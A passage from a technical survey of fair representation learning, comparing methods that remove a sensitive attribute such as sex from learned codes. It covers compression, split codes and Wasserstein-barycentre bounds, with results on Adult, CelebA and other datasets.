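(1 + λ) · reconstruction error + divergence from the prior + λ · divergence between customers

Increasing the removal weight therefore also increases the weight on reconstruction, whereas in the three-part loss removal and reconstruction compete. However, the divergence from the prior already includes the rate once, so rate and reconstruction have equal total weight. This is why N and the constant tie in the coin example. If the decoder is flexible enough to model all records in a group without the code, the code could end up empty. A version for known tasks avoids this by also predicting Y from the code.

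An adversary gives only a lower bound on leakage. Leakage equals H(S) minus the log-loss of the best possible predictor of S, and any real adversary has at least that much loss. If the groups are equal in size and the adversary always answers "50 percent", it measures no leakage, even if the code contains S in full. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) that the gap between measured and true leakage can be arbitrarily large when the choice of adversaries is limited, as it always is in practice.

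The upper bound is a better training target, but it is a poor certificate of how little the code leaks. It depends on H(X|S), which is unknown for real data. With two groups, the code can leak at most one bit about group membership, but a decoder for a record with many fields could easily fall several bits short of the ideal, which would make the bound too loose to be informative.

On the Adult data, Moyer and colleagues compared their method with the Variational Fair Autoencoder and with an adversarial method that Xie and colleagues had published in 2017:

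| Method | Audit accuracy for sex | Accuracy for income |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on leakage | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial method | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Always guessing the larger group | 67.5% | 75.2% |

The new method roughly halved the audit classifier's advantage over guessing, without making income predictions worse. But the audit classifier still did 10 points better than guessing, so the method removed only part of the information. The methods ranked in the same order whether the audit network had zero, one, two or three hidden layers. On the small German credit dataset, their results were too close to rank.

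Gupta and colleagues trace part of the remaining leakage to the decoder. They kept the penalty on the rate but replaced reconstruction with a contrastive task, in which a scoring function has to pick out a record's own code from other codes in the same group. A bureau that needs rebuilt records therefore can't use this method. When they compared the two versions on Adult, the one with a decoder predicted income accurately but allowed large gaps between decisions for men and women, while the contrastive one had much smaller gaps. Their explanation is that good reconstruction requires keeping most of the information in the record, whereas the contrastive task can be solved with a few high-level features.

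### A code made of bits

*Fair Representations by Compression*, by Gitiaux and Rangwala, limits the rate more directly, with a method called Fairness by Binary Compression. The encoder computes a list of numbers, squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1, and rounds it to 0 or 1. The decoder receives these bits and S. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to update the encoder.

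With a deterministic encoder, the rate equals the entropy of the code, which can be much lower than its length. For example, two bits that always agree contain only one bit of information. A separate entropy network estimates this quantity by predicting each bit from the bits before it. The loss is

conditional reconstruction error + β · prediction loss of the entropy network

The encoder and the entropy network are both trained to lower the same prediction loss, so they cooperate, whereas an encoder and an adversary compete. A weak entropy network is also less dangerous than a weak adversary, which underestimates the leakage. The entropy network's loss is at least the true entropy, so a weak network overestimates the code's size.

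Gitiaux and Rangwala tested the method on four datasets. Adult, the COMPAS criminal-justice data and Heritage Health contain records about people, with 4 to 18 groups formed from sex, race or age. The fourth, DSprites, contains artificial images of simple shapes. There, S was the quadrant of a shape's orientation, and the sampling made orientation and shape correlated. None of the encoders received the label of the later task.

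The experiments produced two curves for each dataset. The rate-distortion curve gives the lowest rate that keeps reconstruction error below a chosen limit, and the rate-fairness curve gives the highest rate that keeps an audit classifier's accuracy below a chosen limit. With 50 models trained at each value of β, reconstruction error rose and audit accuracy dropped as the rate fell on all four datasets, which agrees with the theory. Results for individual models varied more on Adult and COMPAS, where the test sets had only 3,256 and 617 people.

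At a given audit accuracy, the binary code predicted the later task better than four rival methods on DSprites and COMPAS, and about as well as the best of them on Adult and Heritage Health. One rival limited the rate by adding noise instead of rounding. The adversarial rival never reached a low audit accuracy on DSprites. Its training may have got stuck at a point where the adversary could predict nothing from any code, which would leave the encoder without a useful gradient.

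On the Adult dataset, without a penalty on bits, a map of the codes had a cluster of women separate from the men. With the penalty at β = 0.35, women's codes lay within or beside clusters of men. Local clustering by sex fell by 30 percent, while clustering by income fell by 8 percent. Clustering by sex was measured as the average distance from each woman to her ten nearest men, relative to the general distance between people. This suggests that compression removed more information about sex than about income, though a classifier can still separate groups whose codes are close together.

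### One model for many rates

*SoFaiR* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2022) avoids training a separate model for every point on the curve by using a code whose precision the user can change after training. Each number in the code is a binary fraction of up to eight bits, and the parameter β determines how many of those bits are kept. In the paper's example, 0.7 becomes 0.699 with eight bits and 0.6875 with five. The coarse code consists of the first bits of the fine one.

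They also prove that the rate-distortion curve determines the lowest possible leakage. Let D be the limit on the number of bits that a conditional decoder may be missing, and R(D) the lowest rate that meets this limit. The minimum leakage is

R(D) + D − H(X|S)

as long as allowing one more missing bit lowers R by at least one bit. Beyond that point it is zero. For the two coins, R(D) is 1 − D and H(X|S) is 1, so the minimum leakage is zero everywhere. In the home-ownership example, an encoder without the customer's sex needs 0.95 bits for perfect reconstruction. H(X|S) is 0.91 bits, so about 0.05 bits must leak (the difference before rounding).

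To compare models, they measured the area under the curve of estimated leakage against reconstruction error, scaled so that smaller values are better:

| Dataset | One adjustable model | The same, without S at the decoder | A separate model for each rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSprites | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Adult, by sex | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Adult, by sex and race | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Heritage Health | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

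Withholding S from the decoder made the result worse on every dataset, and much worse on Adult. A small code therefore works best with a conditional decoder, as the identity implies. The adjustable model did better than separate models on both versions of Adult and worse on the other two datasets. Producing 16 points on the DSprites curve took 8 hours of computing with the adjustable model and 137 with separate models.

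*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026), a recent design for generating synthetic tables, has the same parts but no penalty on the number of bits. Its encoder does not receive S, its code is made of entries from a fixed list, and its decoder receives S. The list caps the number of bits, but below that cap no term in the loss penalizes storing S in the code. Fairness is meant to come from a later step, in which a second network generates records for equal numbers of people from each group.

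Equal numbers of men and women do not guarantee demographic parity, contrary to what Nagesh and colleagues argue, because the records of the two groups can still differ as much as before. Classifiers trained on the synthetic tables treated the groups more equally. Averaged over three datasets, the lower group's rate of positive decisions was 70 percent of the higher group's, a ratio 47 percent better than that of an earlier fair generator. But the classifiers also lost about 15 points of AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. That loss may explain part of the gain, since Cerrato and colleagues note that a weak classifier tends to treat groups similarly when S and Y are correlated.

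### What else a small code loses

In the coin example, the best code kept N despite the penalty on bits, because storing N reduced the error by one bit and added a penalty of less than one bit. With squared error, however, the penalty can remove features that reveal nothing about sex. Suppose the features are independent and normal, with the same distribution in both groups, and the reconstruction error is squared error divided by 2v, where v is a variance that the designer assumes for the decoder. With the rate in nats, the best code then drops every feature whose variance is below β·v. If v = 0.5 and β = 0.8, it drops any feature with a variance under 0.4.

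The loss also depends on which information the encoder drops to save bits. In the hundred-feature example, deleting the sum hides the group and removes little else. If the encoder instead adds noise evenly across the features until the audit accuracy falls to 58 percent, a linear conditional decoder can explain only 4 percent of the variance within groups. Training is not guaranteed to find the less destructive solution.

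Gitiaux and Rangwala tested their adjustable code on real records from the Adult dataset. As they tightened the limit, the code first lost detail about working hours, then about relationship status and occupation, and finally about marital status. The bits that differed most between groups tended to disappear first. A buyer who needs working hours would therefore have to accept a code that reveals more about sex. But these columns are themselves somewhat related to sex. Relationship status includes the values "husband" and "wife", so losing some of that detail is part of removing information about sex.

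The losses may also fall unevenly on different people, as in the compressed faces that Qiu and colleagues studied.

Once a code leaks nothing, making it smaller only loses detail. Zamani and colleagues show that the code from the functional representation lemma has a rate of at most H(X|S). To reach a lower rate r, they send this code for a random share r/H(X|S) of the customers and a constant for everyone else. Leakage stays at zero, but the code keeps no detail about the customers represented by the constant.

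Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, therefore treat zero leakage and a limited rate as separate requirements. They study encoders that receive only X and ask how much the code can reveal about a known outcome Y. Suppose there are three equally common types of record, with women making up 25 percent of the first, 50 percent of the second and 75 percent of the third. A code that indicates only whether a record is of the middle type is independent of sex, since women are half of the middle type and half of the other two combined. It helps predict repayment if the middle type's repayment rate differs from the average of the other two. With only two types, as in the home-ownership example, no useful code is independent of sex.

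Zhong and colleagues define the critical rate as the lowest rate at which a code without leakage can be as useful as possible. In the example of three types, it is 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the full record. Below the critical rate, the code confuses some middle records with others, which makes predictions worse without removing any more information about sex. Their algorithm for finding codes in this range requires a finite set of record types with known probabilities, so it doesn't directly apply to a network that learns from millions of varied files.

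## Can the sensitive information be kept in a separate part of the code?

Limiting the number of bits deletes the sensitive attribute S along with other details, while a split code moves S into a separate part of the code. The encoder returns a sensitive part B, which should hold S, and a kept part K, which should hold everything else. During training the decoder receives both parts, so it can rebuild the whole record. Afterwards the credit bureau sells only K, or overwrites B with random noise before selling both. Split codes have made later decisions more equal, but audits have usually still found S in K.

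The sensitive part, B, replaces the extra input to a conditional decoder. The encoder computes B from the record, so nobody has to supply S after training. For the record of two coins, X = (S, N), the ideal split is B = S and K = N, which gives perfect reconstruction while K leaks nothing about S. Reconstruction is equally perfect if K holds both coins and B is empty, so the loss needs further terms to control where S is stored. The reconstruction error is also measured using both parts. A buyer who receives only K, as a plain decoder does, can't recover whatever only S could explain.

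The chain rule for mutual information shows what those further terms have to achieve:

I(K;S) ≤ I(K;B) + H(S|B)

The first term on the right is the dependence between the two parts, and the second is the number of bits about S that B lacks. If B predicts S poorly, K can reveal S even when the two parts are independent. Suppose the groups are equal in size and B has two values, "man" and "woman", each correct 80 percent of the time. Among the people with each value of B, K could have one value for a fifth of them, all men, a second value for another fifth, all women, and a third value for the rest. K is then independent of B, but an audit classifier that uses only K is right 70 percent of the time.

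### The Flexibly Fair Variational Autoencoder

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) describes a split code for several sensitive attributes at once. With the methods in the previous sections, the bureau would have to train a new encoder for each combination of attributes that different buyers might need removed, such as sex alone or both sex and age.

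The encoder receives the record without the sensitive columns. It returns a normal distribution for K and a single number in B for each yes-or-no attribute. The loss has four terms:

reconstruction error of X from K and B
+ α · error in predicting each attribute from its own number in B
+ γ · dependence among K and the numbers in B
+ divergence from the prior

The prediction in the second term has no parameters of its own. A logistic function turns the number for sex into a probability, so that number has to be high for one sex and low for the other. An adversary estimates the third term by trying to distinguish real codes from fake ones, rather than by predicting S. Each fake code is made by taking K from one person and each number in B from others. If the adversary cannot distinguish real codes from fake ones, the parts are independent. The numbers within K may still depend on each other.

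After training, a user who wants to remove sex from the code can delete the number for sex or replace it with noise. To remove several attributes, the user deletes the number for each one.

The first experiment used the DSprites images of simple shapes, sampled so that shape and horizontal position were correlated. Shape and size were the sensitive attributes, and the later task was to predict position. Creager and colleagues compared their flexibly fair model with two autoencoders that encourage independent numbers in the code but do not use the attributes in training. They deleted the number most correlated with the sensitive attribute from each autoencoder's code. When that attribute was shape, the deletion narrowed the gap in positive predictions by at most about 5 percentage points. The flexibly fair model removed almost the whole gap and lost very little accuracy.

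Creager and colleagues also trained audit classifiers to predict shape from the code without its number for shape. The audit classifiers did worse as α, the weight on how well B predicts the attributes, increased. This agrees with the inequality above, in which the limit on leakage from the kept part falls as the sensitive part predicts the attributes better.

Results on real data were weaker. One dataset contained about 120 statistics on each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The task was to predict violent crime, and the sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, their average income and the share of residents who spoke English poorly. The model was generally more accurate than the other autoencoders at a given gap, but not for every combination of attributes. These three attributes are correlated, which makes two terms of the loss incompatible. If two attributes agree for 80 percent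 of people, the numbers that perfectly predict them share 0.28 bits of information, so they cannot be independent.

On the CelebA photographs, the task was to predict heavy makeup, and the sensitive attributes were being male, being chubby and wearing glasses. Creager and colleagues tested 15 groups and combinations, and neither their model nor the simpler autoencoder they compared it with was better on all of them. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, their model produced no solution with a small gap. Classifiers trained on the averages of the encoder's distributions were more accurate than those trained on random draws, but had much larger gaps. Part of the apparent removal therefore came from noise in K, which anyone with access to the averages can avoid.

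### When S is correlated with a useful trait

Suppose half of the customers have a useful trait T, and T agrees with S for 80 percent of them, in equal groups. The record is X = (S, T). The encoder can treat T in three ways, all of which allow perfect reconstruction from the two parts together:

| What K contains | What B contains | Accuracy for T from K | Audit accuracy for S from K |
|---|---|---|---|
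| T | S | 100% | 80% |
| Nothing | S and T | 50% | 50% |
| A blurred version of T | S | 70% | 50% |

Keeping T in K leaks S, while moving T into the discarded part withholds it from the buyer. In each group, the blurred version of T identifies one fifth who have the trait and one fifth who lack it, and gives everyone else the same value. This is the most accurate code for T that is independent of S, but a loss that rewards only joint reconstruction and independence does not favor it over an empty K.

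In *README*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020) found both failures in the flexibly fair model. They trained it on CelebA with gender as S, then predicted gender and the label "attractive" from each part separately. The sensitive part predicted both more accurately. Its accuracy for attractiveness was 67.4 percent, compared with 62.7 percent for the kept part, so useful information had gone into the part that users discard. The kept part still predicted gender with 69.1 percent accuracy, although always guessing the larger group would be right for only about 57 percent of the dataset. Park and colleagues gave each part 30 numbers, whereas Creager and colleagues used one number per sensitive attribute. The extra numbers in B may have made the first failure worse.

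*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) provided earlier evidence in favour of splitting. It found that codes whose numbers correspond to separate factors consistently led to fairer predictions, across many representations and datasets. However, the sensitive attribute and the prediction target were independent in that study, so it did not test cases where the two are related.

### A third part for shared information

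Park and colleagues' own model, FD-VAE, splits the code into three parts of 20 numbers each: one for the target Y, one for S and one for information related to both. During training, classifiers predict Y from the target part and S from the sensitive part. Adversaries are trained to predict S from the target part and Y from the sensitive part, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. Information that would help either adversary can go into the shared part. A further penalty keeps the three parts independent.

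For the later task, the user discards the sensitive part and cleans the shared part. A single layer transforms it while a new adversary tries to predict S from the result. The classifier then uses the sum of the target part and the cleaned shared part. These are the results for attractiveness, with gender as S:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Kept part of the flexibly fair model | 62.7% | 17.7 points |
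| Target part of a two-part code with the same classifiers and adversaries | 64.1% | 3.4 points |
| Target part of the three-part code | 60.3% | 1.8 points |
| Target part and uncleaned shared part | 67.1% | 19.8 points |
| Target part and cleaned shared part | 64.1% | 1.3 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra classifiers and adversaries, which a two-part code can also use. The third part reduces the gap by another two points at the same accuracy. The shared part is useful to the buyer mainly because it contains the correlated information, and adding it without cleaning restores the whole gap. The third part therefore moves the conflict to the cleaning step, where an adversary has to resolve it. The method also needs Y in training, so it suits a bureau that knows its buyers' task.

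On the UTKFace photographs, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 9.8 to 2.3 points for predicting ethnicity, and from 13.6 to 2.0 for predicting age. Accuracy stayed within a point of the flexibly fair model's. But some of the small gaps come from classifiers that hardly work. When Park and colleagues predicted wavy hair on CelebA, their classifier found only 4 percent of the men with wavy hair and 17 percent of the women. Its accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of gender and hair type, was 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

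*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) splits the code into four parts: one for the target, one for S, one for information shared by the two, and one for everything else. The paper's example of shared information is a moustache, which is related to both gender and the label "attractive". Replacing a face's sensitive and shared parts with another person's made the decoder add makeup to women and moustaches to men. The first three parts have 32 numbers each and the last has 416. Reconstruction got worse when the three small parts had more than 64 numbers each.

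Only the 32 numbers of the target part go to the later classifier, which predicted smiling on CelebA with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 89.2 percent for the flexibly fair model. The equalized-odds gap, here the larger of the two differences in error rates, was 2.1 points compared with 7.6, but the demographic parity gap was worse, at 11.2 points compared with 7.2. Ma and colleagues tuned every method for equalized odds, which may explain the mixed result. Their figures describe the classifier's decisions and do not show how much S remains in the 32 numbers.

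*Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) uses a linear version of the same idea. It separates the directions of an existing representation into those informative only about the target, those informative about both the target and S, and those related to neither. A user can then see which directions the predictor would lose if information about S were removed.

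### Competition between prediction and reconstruction

Reconstruction can also draw unwanted information out of the part of the code used for prediction. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018) splits the code into two parts. Training the predictor pulls information that helps predict Y into the first part, while training the decoder pulls all information about the record into the second. After training, the user keeps the first part and discards the second, along with the details irrelevant to Y that it stores. The method needs no labels for those details.

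This competition between the two tasks does not completely separate the information. The predictor's part can still contain extra details, and the decoder's part can still contain a second copy of what the predictor needs. The method therefore adds a penalty on dependence between the two parts.

The competition can remove lighting from a face-recognition code because lighting doesn't help the prediction. But if sex is correlated with repayment, it helps predict repayment, so the competition puts it in the kept part. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method for this reason. The extended version still handles irrelevant details without labels, but it uses labels for S and penalizes the network if the kept part contains information about S.

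### Null-sampling

An invertible network maps every record to a different code and can run backwards to recover the record exactly. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) splits the code of such a network in two. To produce a cleaned record, the program sets the sensitive part to zero and runs the network backwards:

cleaned record = f⁻¹(K, 0)

Zero is a sensible replacement because training gives each number in the code an average of zero. In the example of two groups on a line, this corresponds to decoding everyone with s halfway between the groups. The output has the same format as the original data, so a person could see what changed in a cleaned photograph.

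The method needs no reconstruction term, since the two parts together always determine the record. The paper contrasts this with an autoencoder, which may give the same code to a familiar record and one unlike the training data, and so lose what distinguishes them. Invertibility guarantees that the information is somewhere in the code, but it does not determine which part S goes into, and a useful trait that ends up in the sensitive part is lost when the program sets that part to zero. By the data processing inequality, the cleaned record leaks no more about S than K does.

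### Noise in a vision transformer

Recent split codes often start from a large pretrained network and have no decoder. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It keeps the transformer's weights fixed and adds two sets of small trainable layers. One set produces a task embedding, a list of numbers for predicting Y, and the other produces a sensitive embedding for predicting S. Training penalizes similarity between the two embeddings and dependence between the task embedding and S.

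The program then limits the length of the sensitive embedding, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that limit, and joins the result to the task embedding. The final classifier uses this combination and is trained with a penalty on the difference in average predictions between the groups. The program continues to add noise after training.

When predicting smiles on CelebA with gender as S, FairNVT had a demographic parity gap of 9.1 points, compared with 16.4 for the same transformer without a fairness method. Accuracy rose from 89.6 to 93.1 percent. When predicting big noses with age as S, the gap fell from 30.8 to 22.9 points, but another method reached 16.1 at nearly the same accuracy. The main ablation has no version that discards the sensitive embedding, so it is unclear whether passing on a noisy copy is better than leaving it out.

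Tang and colleagues trained audit classifiers to predict gender from the embeddings in the smiling task:

| Input to the audit classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensitive embedding without noise | 99.0% |
| Task embedding | 68.3% |
| Sensitive embedding with noise | 51.7% |
| Task embedding and noisy sensitive embedding | 52.1% |
| The same, with a ten-layer audit classifier | 52.4% |
| The same, averaging 5 draws of the noise | 63.6% |
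| The same, averaging 50 draws of the noise | 92.5% |

The 52.1 percent accuracy must understate the true leakage. The combined embedding contains the whole task embedding, so a classifier that ignored the noisy half would be right 68.3 percent of the time. The paper's text gives about 80 percent for the task embedding, which would make the gap larger. The audit classifier also did worse than always guessing the larger group, which would be right roughly 57 percent of the time. The noise evidently made the classifier harder to train, and adding layers did not solve this.

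The last two rows show a separate weakness, which is that a buyer who can request the same person's code many times can recover most of what the noise hid, because averaging k independent draws divides the variance of the noise by k. A bureau could prevent this by drawing the noise once per customer and storing the result. Discarding the sensitive embedding would also avoid the problem, but S would remain in the task embedding. Tang and colleagues warn that the task embedding may not be a reliable debiased code for other tasks.

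### Other designs from 2025

*FairDRL-ST* (2025) combines a split code with a conditional decoder to predict how people move around a city. The decoder receives the kept part and the true value of S, but not the sensitive part. Storing useful traits in the sensitive part therefore cannot lower the reconstruction error, which removes one cause of the loss that Park and colleagues observed. A separate penalty applies when a classifier can predict S from the kept part.

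It is also possible to intervene in diffusion models, which generate data by turning noise into an example step by step. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy for Fair and Private Data* (2025) trains one on the codes of a variational autoencoder to generate synthetic tables. The tables still have a column for the protected group, but training doesn't reward reconstructing it. Instead, the method aims for every group to appear with similar probability, however common it was in the original data. This removes the direct incentive to store S in the code, although reconstructing the other columns can still bring back proxies for S. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) works on the latent representation of an image generator without naming any sensitive attributes in advance. Training therefore doesn't need labels for these attributes, but testing whether a particular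 one has been removed would still require them.

### Whether the split survives an audit

*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed audit of a split code. Its method has no decoder either. It assigns each number in an embedding to a Fair Space or a Sensitive Space, depending on whether the number varies less among people with the same label or among people in the same group. It then uses a kernel measure of dependence to push information about S out of the Fair Space and into the Sensitive Space. The classifier receives only the Fair Space.

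Keeping S in a separate part of the code helped to equalize decisions across groups. On CelebA, where the task was to predict attractiveness, an ordinary network had a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. Penalizing dependence on S across the whole embedding lowered the gap to 26.6, and the full split lowered it to 18.3, with almost the same predictive performance as the penalty alone.

But the audits gave different answers depending on the classifier. The table shows how accurately each one predicted S, averaged over the groups:

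| Dataset | Guessing | Linear audit: ordinary embedding / Fair Space | Nonlinear audit: ordinary embedding / Fair Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50% | 71.7% / 60.5% | 79.1% / 78.5% |
| UTKFace | 33% | 69.4% / 48.9% | 68.2% / 60.6% |
| COMPAS | 25% | 45.1% / 25.3% | 48.5% / 35.2% |

On COMPAS, the linear audit suggests that the sensitive information is completely removed, but a small neural network still does 10 points better than guessing. On Adult, the neural network predicts sex about as well from the Fair Space as from the ordinary embedding. The difference between linear classifiers and neural networks is largest with features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, where a linear classifier identifies gender from the Fair Space with 50 to 64 percent accuracy and a neural network with 89 to 97 percent. Shkabrii and colleagues prove a limit on the demographic parity gap only for linear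 classifiers, which fits these results.

A buyer who has no interest in S can still benefit from the split. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on one of the CLIP Fair Spaces to predict whether a person was young, a task they had not used to make the split. The demographic parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for the ordinary embedding. But a buyer who wants to discriminate could use a neural network to predict gender from the same Fair Space.

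Splitting also creates an unusually revealing part of the code. On the CLIP features, a linear classifier identified gender from the Sensitive Space with about 99 percent accuracy. A bureau that deletes this part from what it sells still has an encoder that can compute it for any customer. Shkabrii and colleagues advise protecting the model's parameters when S must stay private.

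## Can the price of removal be calculated instead of learned?

Poor reconstruction may result from the training or the data. For squared error and a plain decoder, a formula gives the smallest reconstruction error any system can reach if its code reveals nothing about the sensitive attribute S. This minimum depends only on how the records are distributed in each group, so a bureau can compare its trained network's error with it. In simple cases, another formula gives the best encoder, so no adversary or loss weights are needed.

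### The lower bound

The bound uses the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport. Its square, W²(μ,ν), is the smallest average squared distance that records have to move to turn distribution μ into distribution ν. The barycentre of several groups is the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to them, weighted by group size.

If the code Z is independent of S, a plain decoder's rebuilt record X̂ has the same distribution ν in every group. Write μ_s for the distribution of the original records in group s, p_s for the group's share of the population, and μ̄ for the barycentre. Then

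E‖X − X̂‖² = Σ p_s · E[ ‖X − X̂‖² | S = s ] ≥ Σ p_s · W²(μ_s, ν) ≥ Σ p_s · W²(μ_s, μ̄)

The equality splits the average error by group. Within a group, replacing every record with its rebuilt version turns μ_s into ν, so the error is at least the smallest error possible for any way of turning μ_s into ν. This gives the first inequality. The last step holds because no distribution is closer to the groups on average than their barycentre.

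*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) prove this result for predictions of a single number, such as a salary. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) proves it for any finite number of dimensions. In that version, the error of the best fair prediction equals the error of an unrestricted predictor plus the average squared distance to the barycentre. If the prediction target is the record itself, an unrestricted predictor makes no error, so only the distance remains.

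A system can reach the bound if every group's distribution has a density, meaning that no single value or thin slice of values holds a positive share of the people. The encoder then moves each record to the barycentre using the optimal transport map for its group, and the decoder returns the code unchanged. The maps differ between groups, so the encoder needs S as an input.

For yes-or-no columns, the encoder also needs randomness. In the home-ownership example, half of the women and three quarters of the men own a home. The barycentre gives a quarter of each group the value 0, a quarter the value 0.5 and half the value 1. The encoder produces this distribution by randomly assigning 0.5 to half of the women without a home and a third of the men with one. A quarter of all customers are then off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.0625. Changing women's records from non-owner to owner until the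 rates match gives twice that error, because each changed record is off by 1.

With two groups, the bound simplifies to p·(1 − p)·W²(μ₀, μ₁), where p is the share of one group. In the example of two groups on a line, the bound is ¼ · 4 = 1, so no method can do better than the shift used there.

### One column, three answers

Aligning the averages was enough there because the groups had the same spread. Suppose instead that a column follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in one group, and with mean 2 and variance 9 in the other. The groups are equal in size, so the total variance is 6. The reconstruction error added by complete removal now depends on what information the encoder receives and which functions it can compute.

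An encoder that doesn't receive S and can only rescale and shift the column has to send a constant, because any other rescaling leaves one group with three times the spread of the other. Sending a constant gives an error of 6, the whole variance.

An encoder that receives S can add 1 to every record in the group with the lower mean and subtract 1 from every record in the other. Both groups then have mean 1, and the error is only 1. But the spreads still differ, so an audit classifier that assigns codes near 1 to the narrow group and all others to the wide group is right 74 percent of the time. The best classifier on the original column is right 78 percent of the time, so aligning the means removed very little information about S.

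The encoder that reaches the bound also matches the groups' spreads. For normal distributions on a line, W² is the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the standard deviations, here 4 + 4 = 8. The bound is a quarter of that, or 2. The barycentre has mean 1 and variance 4, and the encoder maps X to 1 + 2X in the narrow group and to 1 + ⅔(X − 2) in the wide one. The codes then have the same distribution in both groups, so no classifier can use them to predict the group better than guessing.

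| Code | Encoder needs S | Squared error | Best audit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original column | No | 0 | 78% |
| Halfway to the barycentre | Yes | 0.5 | 65% |
| Means aligned | Yes | 1 | 74% |
| Barycentre | Yes | 2 | 50% |
| Whether X is below −1 | No | 4.2 | 50% |
| Constant | No | 6 | 50% |

An encoder that doesn't take S as input can do better than a constant if it isn't limited to rescaling and shifting. In both groups, 16 percent of the records are below −1, so a code that indicates only whether X is below −1 is independent of S. A decoder that returns the average record for each of the two code values has an error of about 4.2, which is still more than twice the error of the barycentre.

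Moving every record halfway to the barycentre produces half the error of aligning the means and leaks less, with audit accuracy 9 points lower. It still gives the lower error if the decoder for the aligned code uses the remaining leakage to correct its output, which reduces that code's error from 1 to about 0.7.

Xu and Strohmer prove that such partial moves are the best compromises when leakage is measured by the Wasserstein distance between the groups' outputs and fidelity by the root mean squared error. These compromises lie on a straight line between no removal and complete removal, and each moves all records by the same fraction of their route. Moving every record halfway therefore produces only a quarter of the squared error of complete removal. The result doesn't guarantee the lowest possible audit accuracy at each level of error, because audit accuracy is a different measure of leakage.

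### Estimating the barycentre from data

For a single column, the best encoder has an explicit formula:

T_s(x) = Σ p_r · Q_r(F_s(x)), summed over all groups r

F_s(x) is the share of group s with a value of at most x, and Q_r(u) is the value below which a share u of group r lies. A woman who earns more than 70 percent of women is assigned the average of the women's and the men's 70th percentiles, weighted by group size. Computing this only requires sorting each group's values.

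Chzhen and colleagues bound the error from estimating these percentiles. Their program adds a tiny random number to every prediction to break ties, and estimates F and Q on separate halves of each group's data. For any threshold, the share of people whose output is below it may differ between two groups. The largest such difference over all thresholds is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records in the smaller group. When N is 10,000, the bound is 6 percentage points. It holds for any data distribution, but it applies to only one output number at a time.

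The encoder has to move whole records, because aligning each column of a table separately can leave differences in how the columns relate to each other. For example, two columns might each have the same distribution for men and women, but rise together among women and move in opposite directions among men. Anyone's sex could then be predicted almost perfectly from the two columns together, though not from either one alone. Finding the smallest total movement in many dimensions takes a lot of computation.

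Xu and Strohmer simplify the problem by matching only the means and covariances of the groups. They compute a pseudo-barycentre by finding a common covariance matrix iteratively, then using a formula for the linear map that reshapes each group to fit it. If the groups are normally distributed, the result is the true barycentre. Otherwise, it is the best solution that matches means and covariances, and a classifier may still use other differences in the groups' shapes. In their experiments, predictions from the pseudo-barycentre were hardly any worse than those from the exact method.

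If all groups have the same covariance matrix, the bound depends only on the group means. For two groups, it is p·(1 − p) times the squared distance between the means. In the hundred-feature example, the bound is 1, or 1 percent of the total variance. If a bureau's trained network loses 10 percent on such data, most of that loss is avoidable, at least for an encoder that receives S.

Comparing people only with others of similar ability takes much more data. Generali Lince and colleagues divide people into bands by estimated ability and compute a barycentre of the predictions within each band. People in a narrower band are more alike, but the band contains fewer records. With the best number of bands, their bound on the remaining unfairness is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

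### Linear erasure

Many organizations now start from embeddings that a large pretrained model computes from text or images. Concept erasure edits these embeddings after training to remove an attribute such as gender. Its linear form has an exact solution that needs no iterative training.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that every group has the same average embedding if and only if, for every convex loss, such as squared error or log-loss, no linear predictor of S has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, replacing each person's prediction with their group's average prediction can't increase the expected loss. If the groups have the same average embedding, a linear predictor also has the same average prediction for every group, so this replacement gives everyone the same guess.

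Fair principal component analysis uses this condition to compress records. It excludes the direction of the gap between the group averages, then keeps the remaining directions with the most variance. Belrose and colleagues show that the version Kleindessner, Donini and others published in 2023 satisfies their condition with suitable settings. In the hundred-feature example, it can delete only the sum of the features.

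LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest possible edit instead of compressing the record. It computes

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the data to have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. P picks out the directions correlated with S, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the method removes a single direction. The encoder needs S only to fit the formula, so it can later clean records of people whose group is unknown.

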